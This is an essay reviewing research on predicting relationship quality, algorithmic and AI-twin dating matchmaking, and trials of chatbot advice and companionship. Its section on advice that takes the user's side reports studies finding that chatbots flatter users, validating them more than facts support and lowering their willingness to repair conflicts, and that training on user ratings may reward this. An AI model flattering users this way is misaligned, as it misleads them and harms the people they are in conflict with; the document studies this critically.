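*Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality* (Joel, Eastwick and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence on how well anyone can predict relationship satisfaction. For this paper, 86 researchers pooled 43 datasets on 11,196 couples. Both partners answered questionnaires at least twice, and on average the studies surveyed them four times over 14 months. More than half of the couples came from Supporting Healthy Marriage, an American trial of marriage classes, so the sample was less middle-class than most.

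The datasets contained 2,413 measures from the first survey, nearly all of them people's own reports. Joel and colleagues sorted these into facts and judgements about the person, such as age, income and depression, and judgements about the relationship, such as how often the couple fought. They left out trust, intimacy, love and passion, because these may be other names for satisfaction. They then built random forests of 5,000 trees for each dataset, tested each tree on people it had not used, and averaged the results across datasets. These are the shares of variance in people's satisfaction at the first survey that the forests explained:

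| Whose answers | About themselves | About the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own | 19% | 45% |
| Their partner's | 5% | 15% |
| Both | 21% | 46% |

How someone sees their relationship therefore predicts their satisfaction much better than their personality or circumstances do. Adding every other answer from both partners to a person's own view of the relationship didn't improve the prediction. Hearing the boyfriend's side as well as the woman's would hardly help a chatbot guess how satisfied she is. His side would still matter a great deal for working out what is happening between them or whether he is about to leave.

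The most consistent predictors were whether people thought their partner was committed, how much they appreciated their partner, their sexual satisfaction, how satisfied they thought their partner was, and how much the couple fought. Among individual characteristics, general life satisfaction and depression ranked highest, while education, ethnicity and having children mattered little. Joel and colleagues ranked the predictors by how often the random forest models selected them, so the ranking doesn't measure the size of their effects.

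At the last survey, the share of variance explained fell to at most 18 per cent for judgements about the relationship and 12 per cent for traits. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, explaining 18 per cent of the variance reduces the typical error from 1.2 points to about 1.1. The figure for traits is close to the roughly 9 per cent that Burgess and Wallin got from the backgrounds of engaged couples in the 1930s. Traits and background questions seem to contain a little information about a couple's future, and researchers have not learned much more from them by using more data or better algorithms.

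Joel and colleagues found it even harder to predict whose satisfaction would rise or fall, and none of their models explained more than 5 per cent of the differences.

The results are a useful benchmark, but the figures may be a little too high because the team picked the predictors for each forest using the same people they tested it on. They also left out people's earlier satisfaction, because they wanted to explain satisfaction rather than forecast it. For forecasting, it would probably be the best predictor. If satisfaction at the start and end of a study correlated at 0.6, the first score alone would explain 36 per cent of the variation in the second, twice as much as the relationship judgements did.

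Later studies have mostly confirmed the pattern. *Securing Your Relationship* (Eder, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) followed 313 people, mostly in Austria, Poland, Spain and the Czech Republic, through seven weeks of the first Covid-19 lockdowns. A linear model explained 29 per cent of the differences in relationship quality, and a method based on decision trees explained 22 per cent. The strongest predictors included attachment style, meaning how anxious people are about being abandoned and how much they avoid closeness. Again, the models could not predict how relationship quality would change over time.

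The main change since 2020 is in how to interpret the 45 per cent. In 2026 Kim, Joel and colleagues found that most relationship questions partly measure one overall feeling about the relationship, so part of the figure may come from using that feeling to predict itself. If so, the questions give a forecaster less information than the 45 per cent suggests, which would also help explain why the figure is so much lower by the last survey.

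### Signs of a coming break-up

Predicting whether a couple will separate is different from predicting how satisfied they will be, and the easiest separations to predict are those already under way. In *Predicting Divorce and Permanent Separation*, Booth, Johnson and colleagues tested a scale that asks married people whether they have thought about divorce and what steps they have taken towards it. High scorers were nine times more likely to divorce than low scorers, and the risk rose as people moved from thinking about divorce to acting on it. The scale does predict divorce, but mostly from what at least one spouse already knows. Much uncertainty also remains. For example, if 3 per cent of low scorers divorced, 27 per cent of high scorers would, and the other 73 per cent would stay married.

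Doubts before the wedding are a weaker sign. *Do cold feet warn of trouble ahead* reports that at least one partner in two-thirds of the couples had felt uncertain about marrying. About 19 per cent of the women with doubts divorced within four years, compared with 8 per cent of the women without. Doubts predicted divorce among women even after the researchers adjusted for how satisfied the women were with the marriage. But about four in five of the women with doubts were still married.

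Hilpert, Vowels and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion dynamic patterns between intimate relationship partners predict their separation*, looked for signs of separation that the partners themselves might not notice. They asked Belgian couples to discuss each other's most annoying characteristics for ten minutes and their most valuable ones for another ten. Each partner then watched a video of the discussions and moved a joystick to show, second by second, how good or bad they had felt. Two years later, 17 of the 98 couples had broken up.

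The researchers measured how far each couple's feelings rose and fell at the same rate, which they call coupling. They gave this to a random forest, along with each partner's average feeling and how much it varied. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the forest scored 0.1 using the conversation about good qualities and about 0 using the one about annoying habits. The 0.1 score fell to roughly zero when the researchers shuffled the order of each person's ratings, which destroyed the coupling. Couples who stayed together had tended to be more closely coupled.

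A score of 0.1 is very low. If the forest had predicted that 17 couples would separate, about 4 of them would have done so, compared with 3 if the 17 had been chosen at random. Hilpert and colleagues ran the analysis 50 times and report that the result was stable, but each run used the same 98 couples. With so few, a score of 0.1 could easily arise by chance. The idea that partners who share good moods stay together longer is appealing, but testing it would take a much larger sample. It is also hard to reconcile with Gottman's view that the signs of separation appear during conflict, though the Belgian couples felt fairly positive even while discussing each other's faults, so they may not have argued much.

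In 2025 the psychologists Janina Bühler and Ulrich Orth used large national surveys from Germany, Australia and Britain to track relationship satisfaction up to a break-up, comparing people who later separated with similar people who didn't. Among those who separated, satisfaction fell slowly for years and then dropped steeply. The steep drop began between about seven months and a little over two years before the separation. People who ended the relationship became unhappy earlier than people whose partners left them.

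Bühler and Orth could line people up by the date of their separation only because they already knew it, so their research doesn't show whether a steep drop in satisfaction is the warning sign that Gottman was looking for. A couple in the middle of a drop don't know whether they will recover. Suppose that in one year 40 of 1,000 couples are in the steep decline before a break-up, while another 80 have an equally steep drop after a baby or a redundancy and then recover. A model that detected every steep drop and predicted a break-up each time would be wrong two-thirds of the time. To turn this research into forecasts, researchers would have to start with couples whose satisfaction has just fallen and count how many recover.

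### Why change is hard to predict

Some of the events that change a relationship happen after the couple fill in the questionnaire. In one long-running study, the reasons divorced Americans most often gave for their divorce were infidelity, incompatibility, drinking or drug use, and growing apart, according to Sliding vs Deciding, the blog of the marriage researcher Scott Stanley. A questionnaire could pick up an existing drinking problem, but not an affair that begins later. Joel and colleagues suggest that researchers might explain change better if they also recorded events as they happened, such as stress at work or the birth of a child.

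The lockdown study partly tested this, because Eder and colleagues included local infections, deaths and government restrictions in their models. None of these helped predict relationship quality. But everyone in a country faced the same restrictions, and the study measured relationship quality with a single question that had four possible answers, so a couple could become noticeably unhappier without changing their answer.

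Random error also matters more for change than for satisfaction at one moment. Someone's change in satisfaction is their second score minus their first, so it contains the errors of both. Most of what is stable about the person cancels out. If the scores are equally spread at both surveys, and the errors are unrelated,

reliability of change = (reliability − correlation between the two scores) ÷ (1 − correlation between the two scores)

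The Dyadic Adjustment Scale has a reported two-week reliability of 0.87. If scores on two surveys correlate at 0.7, the reliability of the change between them is (0.87 − 0.7) ÷ (1 − 0.7), or about 0.57. If the correlation is 0.8, the reliability falls to 0.35. A perfect model might therefore explain between a third and a little over half of the variation in change. Noise makes change much harder to predict, but the models explain only 5 per cent, far below this limit.

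Heyman pointed to another reason when he told Slate that predicting the future of one marriage is like predicting the price of a single stock, rather than the whole market. Economists have long argued that changes in a share's price are hard to predict because the price already reflects what traders know. People's ratings of their relationships may similarly reflect what they expect to happen. If a woman expects her boyfriend to take a job abroad next year, she is probably already less satisfied because of it, and her rating will later change mostly because of things she didn't expect. Nobody seems to have tested how far ahead people look when they rate a relationship, but the idea would explain why a questionnaire can be informative about the present and nearly useless for predicting what will change.

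Finally, couples can react to the forecast. Suppose the counselling service that used the 80 per cent test told all 260 couples that they were likely to separate, and one in ten of the 180 couples who would have stayed together lost heart and broke up. Then 98 of the warned couples would separate instead of 80, and 38 per cent of the warnings would be right instead of 31 per cent. The test would look more accurate because its warnings had broken up 18 couples. If instead the warning persuaded 20 of the 80 couples who were heading for separation to repair their relationship, only 23 per cent of the warnings would come true, and the test would look less accurate.

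The Gottman Institute tells couples that a bad forecast is no reason to give up, because they can replace the habits that predict divorce with better ones. That would work if the habits cause divorce. But contempt may instead be a symptom of a marriage that is failing for other reasons, and then a couple could learn to hide it without being any happier. Building Strong Families tested three relationship courses for unmarried parents, one of them based on Gottman's work, and found no improvement in relationship quality on average. Those couples had joined because they were having a baby, not because a test had warned them. To find out how a warning affects couples, researchers would have to choose at random which couples to tell their forecast.

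## Matching people who have not met

Couples in relationship research can describe their relationship. A dating service has to predict how two strangers will get on, when the best predictors, such as how committed each thinks the other is, don't exist yet. It has what people say about themselves and, if they have used the service for a while, a record of whom they have liked.

### Three parts of a rating

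Suppose three women each go on short dates with the same three men and rate from 1 to 9 how much they would like to see each man again.

| | Dan | Ed | Finn | Woman's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Beth | 8 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Cara | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Man's average | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Each rating breaks down as

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + other person's popularity + pair part

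Ana's ratings average one point above the overall average of 5, so her generosity is +1. Finn's popularity is −2. Ana's expected rating of Finn is therefore 5 + 1 − 2 = 4. She gave him 5, so the pair part, which is specific to the two of them, is +1. In real data, the pair part also contains random error.

A service that used only popularity would recommend Dan to all three women, but he can be matched with only one. If the service has to pair off all six people, generosity and popularity don't affect which arrangement scores highest, because each person counts once and these parts always add up to 15. Putting Ana with Finn, Beth with Dan and Cara with Ed gives a total of 18, while putting Ana with Dan, Beth with Ed and Cara with Finn gives 12. The whole difference comes from the pair part, which is what dating companies mean when they advertise compatibility. A real service would also need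 a second table with the men's ratings of the women, since both people have to want the match.

### Four minutes with a stranger

Joel, Eastwick and Finkel (2017), in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?*, tested whether questionnaires can predict each part. They recruited 350 students for speed-dating events in 2005 and 2007. A week or two beforehand, the students spent half an hour answering questions about their personality, values and ideal partner, which gave 182 measures in the first group and 112 in the second. Each student then had about twelve four-minute dates and rated their desire for each person straight afterwards. The pair part accounted for roughly a third of the differences between ratings, popularity for about a quarter and generosity for about an eighth.

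Random forests explained 5 to 18 per cent of the differences in generosity and 18 to 27 per cent of those in popularity. People who called themselves attractive tended to be popular. For the pair part, the share explained ranged from about −5 to 1 per cent, so most of those models did worse than guessing the average. The researchers then built models on the 2005 students and tested them on the 2007 students. Predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.19 for generosity and 0.26 for popularity. For the pair part, the correlation was −0.06 for men's desire and 0.02 for women's.

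The method does not seem to be at fault, because the random forests detected combinations of two people's traits when the researchers invented data in which desire depended on them. The part of desire specific to a pair also seems to be real, since people's impressions of a date explained 16 to 29 per cent of it. But the strongest predictor among those impressions was chemistry, which is nearly the same thing as desire, so this does not show that anyone could have forecast it before they met.

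The students were all about the same age, and a service with a more varied membership could predict a good deal just by ruling out matches between 20-year-olds and 60-year-olds. Four minutes may also be too short for character to matter much. Joel and colleagues add that attraction might depend on many combinations of traits, each with an effect so small that only a study of many thousands of people could detect it.

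### What people say they want

A much larger study, *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 10,358 people in 43 countries about 35 traits. It did find a small effect of one kind of combination, the match between what someone wants and what their partner is like.

Nearly everyone wants a kind partner and is happier with one, so comparing people's ideals directly with their partners' traits would make kindness look like good matching. The researchers therefore subtracted the average from the ratings of each trait. They could then test whether, for example, a man who cares unusually much about humour and unusually little about ambition has a partner who is unusually funny and unambitious. People whose match was one standard deviation better rated their partner 0.19 standard deviations higher, so matching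 accounted for less than 4 per cent of the variance in those ratings. The effect fell to 0.11 after the researchers allowed for how well each partner fitted what people in general want. For single traits, the effect averaged 0.04.

Effects this small would be hard to detect among 350 speed-daters, so the two studies are compatible. Even 0.19 may be too high, because participants in this kind of research usually rate their partner's traits themselves, and happy people may give generous ratings.

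People also misjudged what mattered to them. Attractiveness affected their feelings about a partner more than they said it would, especially among women. Women overestimated how much they cared about a partner's earning potential, and men underestimated it. An app that lets women filter out men below a certain salary may therefore hide some they would have liked.

### Traits that people bring to every relationship

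Personality questionnaires can look much more useful for predicting relationship quality than for predicting first attraction. Großmann, Hottung and Krohn-Grimberghe (2019), in *Machine learning meets partner matching*, gave personality tests to people in existing couples and asked 192 of them about their relationship four years later. Their model explained 37 per cent of the differences in relationship quality among people it had not been trained on.

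But a person's own traits alone explained 33 per cent, while the partner's traits alone explained 7 per cent. Measures of the partners' similarity added nothing. If that is right, a service could forecast that a woman will be dissatisfied in her relationships, but choosing her a different partner would help little.

The figure of 33 per cent is probably too high for strangers. Half of the participants had been with their partner for more than three years when they took the tests, and an unhappy relationship may lead someone to describe herself as insecure in love. By the end, 55 of the 192 had separated, and the quality score counted separation as a bad result. Großmann and colleagues cite national surveys from Australia, Britain and Germany where broad personality traits explained far less: about 6 per cent for a person's own traits, 1 to 3 per cent for the partner's, and under 0.5 per cent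 for similarity.

To test matching properly, researchers would have to question people before they meet and follow them into relationships. This takes many participants, because romantic interest often doesn't lead to a relationship. Eastwick, Joel and colleagues (2021) came closer than most in *Predicting Romantic Interest during Early Relationship Development*, following 208 single people for seven months as they reported on 1,065 potential partners.

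### From Operation Match to eHarmony

Companies began matching people before this research was done. In 1965 a group of Harvard students started Operation Match, which charged other students $3 to fill in a questionnaire about themselves and their ideal date. A rented computer compared the answers, and each customer received a list of names and phone numbers. The founders had no data on which couples had got on well, so they had to guess which answers should go together.

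The psychologist Neil Clark Warren founded eHarmony in 2000. He said he had studied thousands of married couples and that the spouses in happy marriages were alike in important ways. New members answered several hundred questions, and the company chose their matches instead of letting them browse profiles.

Introducing similar strangers may not produce happy couples, even if happy couples are more alike than unhappy ones. In a 2012 review of online dating, Finkel, Eastwick and three other psychologists concluded that no company had produced convincing evidence that its matching formula worked. They argued that similarity in personality explains very little of how satisfied couples are. Much of what matters, such as how the partners treat each other and what stress they face, appears only after they have met.

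A 2013 survey of about 19,000 Americans who had married since 2005 found that marriages that began online were slightly happier and slightly less likely to have ended (about 6 per cent had, against nearly 8 per cent of other marriages). eHarmony paid for the survey, but the results could not show that the company's matching formula helped, because the survey covered every way of meeting online, including sites without a formula, and people who date online may differ from those who don't.

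In January 2018 Britain's Advertising Standards Authority banned an eHarmony poster on the London Underground that promised a "scientifically proven matching system". eHarmony had sent the regulator research on its members' relationships, but the regulator ruled that the research did not show that using the service gave people a better chance of lasting love than not using it.

### OkCupid's false scores

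OkCupid, founded in 2004, calculated its match score more openly. Users answered questions, marked which answers they would accept from someone else, and said how much each question mattered. Roughly,

match = √(share of her points that he earns × share of his points that she earns)

If his answers earn 80 per cent of the points she assigned, and her answers earn 45 per cent of the points he assigned, their match is √(0.80 × 0.45), or 60 per cent.

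In 2014 Christian Rudder, one of the founders, revealed that the company had shown some users false scores without telling them. He published how often a first message led to an exchange of at least four messages:

| True score | Users saw 30% | Users saw 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 17% |
| 90% | 16% | 20% |

Pairs with a high true score talked more whichever number they saw, so the score did carry some information. But telling a badly matched pair that they were well matched helped almost as much as a real match of 90 per cent, perhaps because people who expect to get on make more effort. A company that compares its recommended pairs with other pairs will therefore overstate how good its formula is, unless both groups believe the same thing about their match. Also, a pair that exchanges four messages may never form a relationship.

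### What the AI matchmakers promise

Dating companies now make similar promises about AI. Marketplace's *Dating apps are refocusing in hopes of regaining users* (2026) reports that the industry's revenue fell in 2025 for the first time. Grindr, an app used mainly by gay men, has launched Edge, a $120-a-month service that assesses how compatible two profiles are and recommends dates. Hinge uses AI more modestly, to suggest opening lines. Match Group, which owns Hinge and Tinder, promotes Chemistry, an "AI-driven Interactive Matching feature" on Tinder.

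New companies want AI to replace browsing profiles. The South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026) describes a party held by the start-up Known, where guests received envelopes naming the person its AI matchmaker had chosen for them. According to SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates (Aug '26)* (2026), Hinge's founder, Justin McLeod, has raised $18 million for Overtone, a voice-based matchmaking service. Overtone's press release calls the service "grounded in relationship science", a claim similar to eHarmony's.

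The companies publish little about what happens to the couples. Umoh reports in *Tinder revolutionized dating, then stopped innovating* that Tinder's chief executive, Spencer Rascoff, now judges the app by "sparks", conversations in which matched users exchange at least six messages each way. Tinder says that these conversations are more likely to lead to flirting and plans to meet. Matches are up 14 per cent on a year earlier, and more users are reaching a spark. These figures indicate whether people enjoy the app better than revenue does, but they don't measure whether users enjoy their dates.

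Tokyo's city government, which runs its own dating app, does count marriages, and SEXTECHGUIDE reports a total of 285 couples. Whether that is a good result depends on how many people signed up and how many of them would have married anyway. If 20,000 people had joined, for example, the 570 people in those couples would be just under 3 per cent of them.

### What an app can learn

An app has one advantage over the speed-dating researchers, which is that it can record what people do. Suppose Ana has liked a hundred profiles, and most women who liked the same hundred also liked Finn's. The app can recommend Finn to her without identifying why she might like him, and such patterns capture some of the attraction specific to a pair that questionnaires miss. With millions of users, an app can become good at predicting whom Ana will like and who will reply to her.

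But Ana is reacting to a profile, and profiles aren't always true. A woman in Chicago told Marketplace about a date who was shorter than he had said and had no job, although his profile listed one. An app that learns from her like learns that she is interested in the man his profile described.

Dating apps lose most of the evidence when couples who get on swap phone numbers and stop writing in the app. If Ana then closes her account, she may have fallen in love with Finn or given up on dating, and the app's records look the same in both cases. In 2018 Hinge began asking users whether they had met a match in person and whether they would want to see that kind of person again. But the answers cover only a first date, and people who have left the app don't answer. A system trained mostly on likes and replies will therefore learn to produce likes and replies, and optimising such a proxy is dangerous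 in many areas besides dating.

### Sending a stand-in

The most serious objection to this pessimism is that the pair part comes from what happens between two people, so a matchmaker should simulate their meeting instead of comparing questionnaires. With language models, a company could build an AI stand-in, or "twin", for each user, let the twins talk, and introduce the people whose twins got on. *Who are you?* (2026) suggests that twins could hold thousands of these conversations, with their users' consent, and make dating less exhausting.

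Early tests of the idea were weak. In *CogniPair* (2025), 20 people watched recordings of their own twins on simulated speed dates and gave the twins' behaviour an average of 5.6 out of 7 for faithfulness. A faithful twin may still be no use for choosing a partner. In *Love First, Know Later*, Shang, Yan and Liu (2025) compared simulated dates with the results of real speed dates. Using only what was known before the dates, their best method had an AUC of 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing, while a simple regression had 0.61. Their method had a slightly higher F1 score, 0.67 against 0.66. These results look more like a tie, although the researchers describe their method as beating the baselines.

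Shang and colleagues also prove that the recommended matches approach the best possible ones as the simulated people become more like the real ones. The proof assumes that a few critical moments decide how a relationship goes, and that people behave predictably in those moments. Someone who doubts that compatibility can be forecast will doubt these assumptions.

The best evidence so far comes from Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*. They used recordings of video calls of at least 25 minutes between strangers, who afterwards rated how much they liked each other from 1 to 7. The researchers set aside 355 calls between 710 people. They built each person's twin from that person's other calls, using personality scores, basic facts and three excerpts of speech. Each pair of twins then talked four times, and the model rated how much the two had liked each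 other. These are the correlations with how much the real pair liked each other:

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Both people's questionnaires | 0.24 |
| Twins' conversations | 0.28 |
| Transcript of the real call | 0.32 |
| Questionnaires and ratings from other calls | 0.33 |

The simulated conversations were nearly as informative as the real ones. The correlation vanished when the researchers substituted a conversation between another pair's twins, so the model was not just producing plausible numbers. The twins' conversations also added information beyond the questionnaires and past ratings combined, with a partial correlation of 0.16, which means they explained about 2 per cent of the remaining differences.

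It is unclear how much of this is the pair part. A pair's average liking also depends on how generous and how popular both people are, and a twin of a charming man will probably be charming to everyone. The past ratings should account for that, but each person had only one to three of them, so they measure generosity and popularity only roughly. Each person also appeared in only one of the 355 calls, so the data can't separate the parts as the table of Ana, Beth and Cara does. To separate them, each twin would need to talk to many others. Researchers would then have to check whether the differences left after accounting for generosity and popularity predicted the corresponding differences between real people.

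The twins also predicted their owners' ratings poorly. They gave partners about 4.4 on average, while people gave 6.0. They correctly identified which of two people had liked the other more in 53 to 54 per cent of pairs, compared with 56 per cent for predictions based on a person's own past ratings. Training the twins to talk more like their owners made the predictions worse, partly because those twins kept repeating whole sentences. Adding a small model that had learned from other real calls how people turn impressions into ratings improved the predictions, to a correlation of 0.38.

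Simulation lost most of the information when Ye and colleagues tried the method on people negotiating with each other. Transcripts of the real negotiations predicted liking at 0.52, while the twins' simulated negotiations predicted it at only 0.16, below a simple statistical baseline. Nobody has tested whether a first date is more like the friendly video calls or the negotiations. The calls involved no romance, and most people liked the stranger they talked to, whereas the speed-daters' ratings averaged about 5 out of 9.

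Better models will probably make better twins, and people may tell an AI matchmaker things that they would never put in a questionnaire. But a twin can only act on what its owner has already said and done, and the evidence from transcripts suggests a low limit on this approach. Even a record of what two people said to each other explained only about a tenth of the differences in liking after one call, and how they will feel after five years should be harder to predict.

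Dating companies could test whether their matching methods work. They could introduce half of a group of willing users to the people their system recommends, and the other half to people chosen at random from those of suitable age and location. Both groups would have to see the same description of their matches, because OkCupid found that telling people they were a good match made them more likely to start a conversation. A year later, the company would ask all of them, including those who had deleted the app, whether they were in a relationship and how happy they were. No dating company seems to have published such a trial.

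## Trials of AI advice, coaching and companionship

Dating companies have mostly not tested whether their matches last, but researchers have begun to test chatbots. They randomly assign who talks to one, what about and for how long, then ask everyone the same questions. In principle, such a trial could show whether people who are unsure about a partner do better after asking a chatbot. The trials so far suggest that people take a chatbot's advice seriously, but that the advice rarely measurably changes how they feel a few weeks later.

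### Twenty minutes of advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, ran the most direct test of everyday advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) describes the trial, which involved 2,302 people who roughly matched the UK population. Each participant picked health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered questionnaires about mood and wellbeing. Most then spent 20 minutes discussing a problem in that area with GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used at the time, while a randomly chosen control group talked to the same model about their hobbies. Everyone repeated the questionnaires immediately afterwards, and about 95 per cent did so again two to three weeks later.

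By then, 75.6 per cent of the people who had sought personal advice said they had followed it, including 62 per cent of those with the most serious problems. Giving the model a participant's personal details raised the overall share who said this from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. But 59.5 per cent of the control group, who had only talked about hobbies, also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Some of the 75.6 per cent may therefore have taken only small, easy suggestions, or said they followed the advice to please the researchers.

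The team measured wellbeing by combining ten questionnaires, on subjects such as depression, anxiety and mood, into one score. Such scores usually have a standard deviation of about 1, so differences between groups are roughly effect sizes. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 lower than people who had discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later they scored 0.02 lower, with a plausible range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. If life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 1.8 points, a benefit of 0.04, the top of that range, would equal about 0.07 points on the 0–10 scale. Even if the whole benefit went to the three-quarters who followed the advice, they would gain only about 0.1 points each.

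People who followed the advice improved by 0.11 more than people who ignored it. This doesn't show that the advice worked, because in the control group, people who followed suggestions about their hobbies improved by 0.17 more than those who didn't. This is likely because people who are ready to change something both act on suggestions and start to feel better.

Discussing a problem with GPT-4o was no better for wellbeing than having a pleasant chat with it. The trial had no control group that went without GPT-4o, so it is unclear whether either kind of conversation was better than none. Scores in both groups were back near their starting point by the follow-up, so any general benefit of chatting was probably small.

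The researchers found no sign of lasting harm. Between 6 and 8 per cent of people in each group crossed the threshold for possible depression or anxiety by the follow-up, whatever they had talked about. However, the team had added a filter that blocked harmful replies, which 22 participants would otherwise have seen. The trial was also too small to detect rare but severe harms. A harm that affected one user in 10,000 would probably not have occurred among the 2,302 participants, but it would have affected 80,000 of the roughly 800 million people then using ChatGPT.

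### Advice that takes the user's side

Advice can affect the person the user is quarrelling with even if it leaves the user's own wellbeing unchanged. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she read her boyfriend's messages because he had seemed distant, and that he is now furious. The chatbot could tell her that he has a reason to be angry, or that her need for honesty makes sense. Researchers call the second reply sycophancy when it validates her more than the facts support.

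Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that, across their tests, 11 language models approved of what users had done about 50 per cent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on who was in the wrong. The team chose only posts whose writers had lost the vote. On average, the models told these writers they were not at fault in 51 per cent of cases.

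Two experiments then tested how such replies affect people. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the Reddit voters. In the second, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot set up either to take their side or not to. The table shows how answers from people who got the sycophantic version differed from the others', on scales from 1 to 7.

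| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right they felt | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Willingness to repair the relationship, such as by apologising or changing one's own behaviour, was 28 per cent lower after sycophantic replies in the first experiment and 10 per cent lower in the second. The second figure is the better guide to real life because participants in that experiment cared about the conflict and knew its details. The sycophantic replies may have had this effect because they were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. People nevertheless rated these replies 9 per cent better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

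The experiments compared two chatbots, so they don't show how willing people would have been to make up if they had asked nobody. Part of the gap may come from the franker chatbot persuading people to apologise. The researchers also recorded intentions, and people don't always apologise when they mean to. Making up isn't always the right outcome either. If the boyfriend were violent, a chatbot that made the woman more willing to apologise would harm her. Cheng and colleagues steered participants towards fairly minor conflicts, where making up is usually sensible, so their result shouldn't be applied to abusive relationships.

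Effects like these may build up. A longer study by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that repeated exposure to sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying. Users also have difficulty noticing the problem. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot had undermined users' judgement, and The Decoder reports that people at first rated conversations with these signs favourably. Companies that train models on users' ratings may therefore be training them to flatter.

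### Growing used to a chatbot

In Google DeepMind's study *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on set topics, such as repairing a strained relationship, for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had no information about them, another's had access to their earlier conversations, and a third's had a profile of them that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from a long questionnaire.

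In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session, by 0.19 standard deviations a day, and found it more competent and more useful. By the end they were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends (by 0.62 standard deviations), experts (0.66) or acquaintances (1.26). The researchers report that comfort with asking people fell during the week, except among participants whose chatbot had the written profile. They suggest that people recognise a chatbot with a written profile as a machine, while one that remembers yesterday's conversation seems more like a friend and can more easily take a friend's place.

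That explanation is plausible but rests on little evidence. The profile group differed clearly from the group with no personalisation on only one measure, comfort with asking experts, and the difference was about 0.3 standard deviations. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and five days of questions about difficult relationships might put anyone off asking acquaintances for help. The trial measured people's attitudes to advice and to the chatbot, not whether their relationships improved.

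Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a longer trial and varied how much the chatbot acted like a friend. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers worked out which changes to those numbers made Llama-3.1-70B act like a friend, for example by joking, claiming feelings and confiding in the user. They applied these changes in different amounts, or in reverse, to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. In the trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or politics. Another 1,506 had a single conversation and answered a final survey a month later.

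At first, people found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones, by 11 points on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and got used to the cold ones. The most popular version was moderately warm. People did not find the warm versions more helpful than the cold ones.

People who talked to the warm versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended and felt 10 points better understood. Over the month, the sadness increased while the feeling of being understood faded. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as people continuing to want something that they like less and less. But the sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people are often a little sad when a routine ends. Four weeks of conversations brought no discernible benefit to people's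 psychological or social health, which matters more to someone considering an AI companion than these signs of attachment.

### A coaching app for students

The most encouraging trial tested Flourish, an app designed to improve wellbeing through short conversations with a chatbot called Sunnie. Sunnie, which ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, asks users how they feel and suggests exercises, such as listing three good things, complimenting someone or going for a walk. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 486 American undergraduates either got the app for six weeks or went on a waiting list. They received course credit for answering surveys.

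After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings than the waiting group, with an effect size of 0.33. They also became less lonely and felt a stronger sense of belonging at their university. Their scores on mindfulness and on a general measure of flourishing held steady, while the waiting group's scores declined. The app had no detectable effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

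The 0.33 figure probably overstates the app's effect. The gap in positive feelings widened by 0.22 points every two weeks, or 0.66 points over the trial, but it was 1.09 points at the end. Some of the gap therefore seems to have been there at the start by chance, and the part that grew during the trial is closer to 0.2 standard deviations. The other results are also fragile, because all eight statistically significant results in the main analysis had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that plausible changes in how people space the points on a scale could remove the significance of most results in that range.

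Two of the authors work for the company that makes the app and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares. The other three, who led recruitment and data collection, declare no conflicts of interest. The team registered its hypotheses in advance and published its data, which limits how far anyone could have shaped the results. Comparing the app with a waiting list still favors the app, because students knew whether they were getting something meant to make them happier. The researchers acknowledge that this knowledge, rather than the app's content, may account for some of the benefit.

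### Two weeks without AI

Most trials give people a chatbot, but hundreds of millions already use one, so *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of taking it away. The 625 participants were Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and 84 per cent of them used it most often for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for 14 days in one group and one day in the other. The first group could earn a bonus of $80 for complying, and the second $5.71.

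People who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the control group (effect size 0.10). They saw more people in person (0.18), felt better supported (0.10) and worked about as many hours as before. Some said they asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking ChatGPT. The researchers think small requests like these help people stay in touch, so a tool that answers them may leave its users lonelier even if they never talk to it about their feelings. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16, perhaps because the people who had given up AI were still using it less, by their own account. Mood and general wellbeing didn't change.

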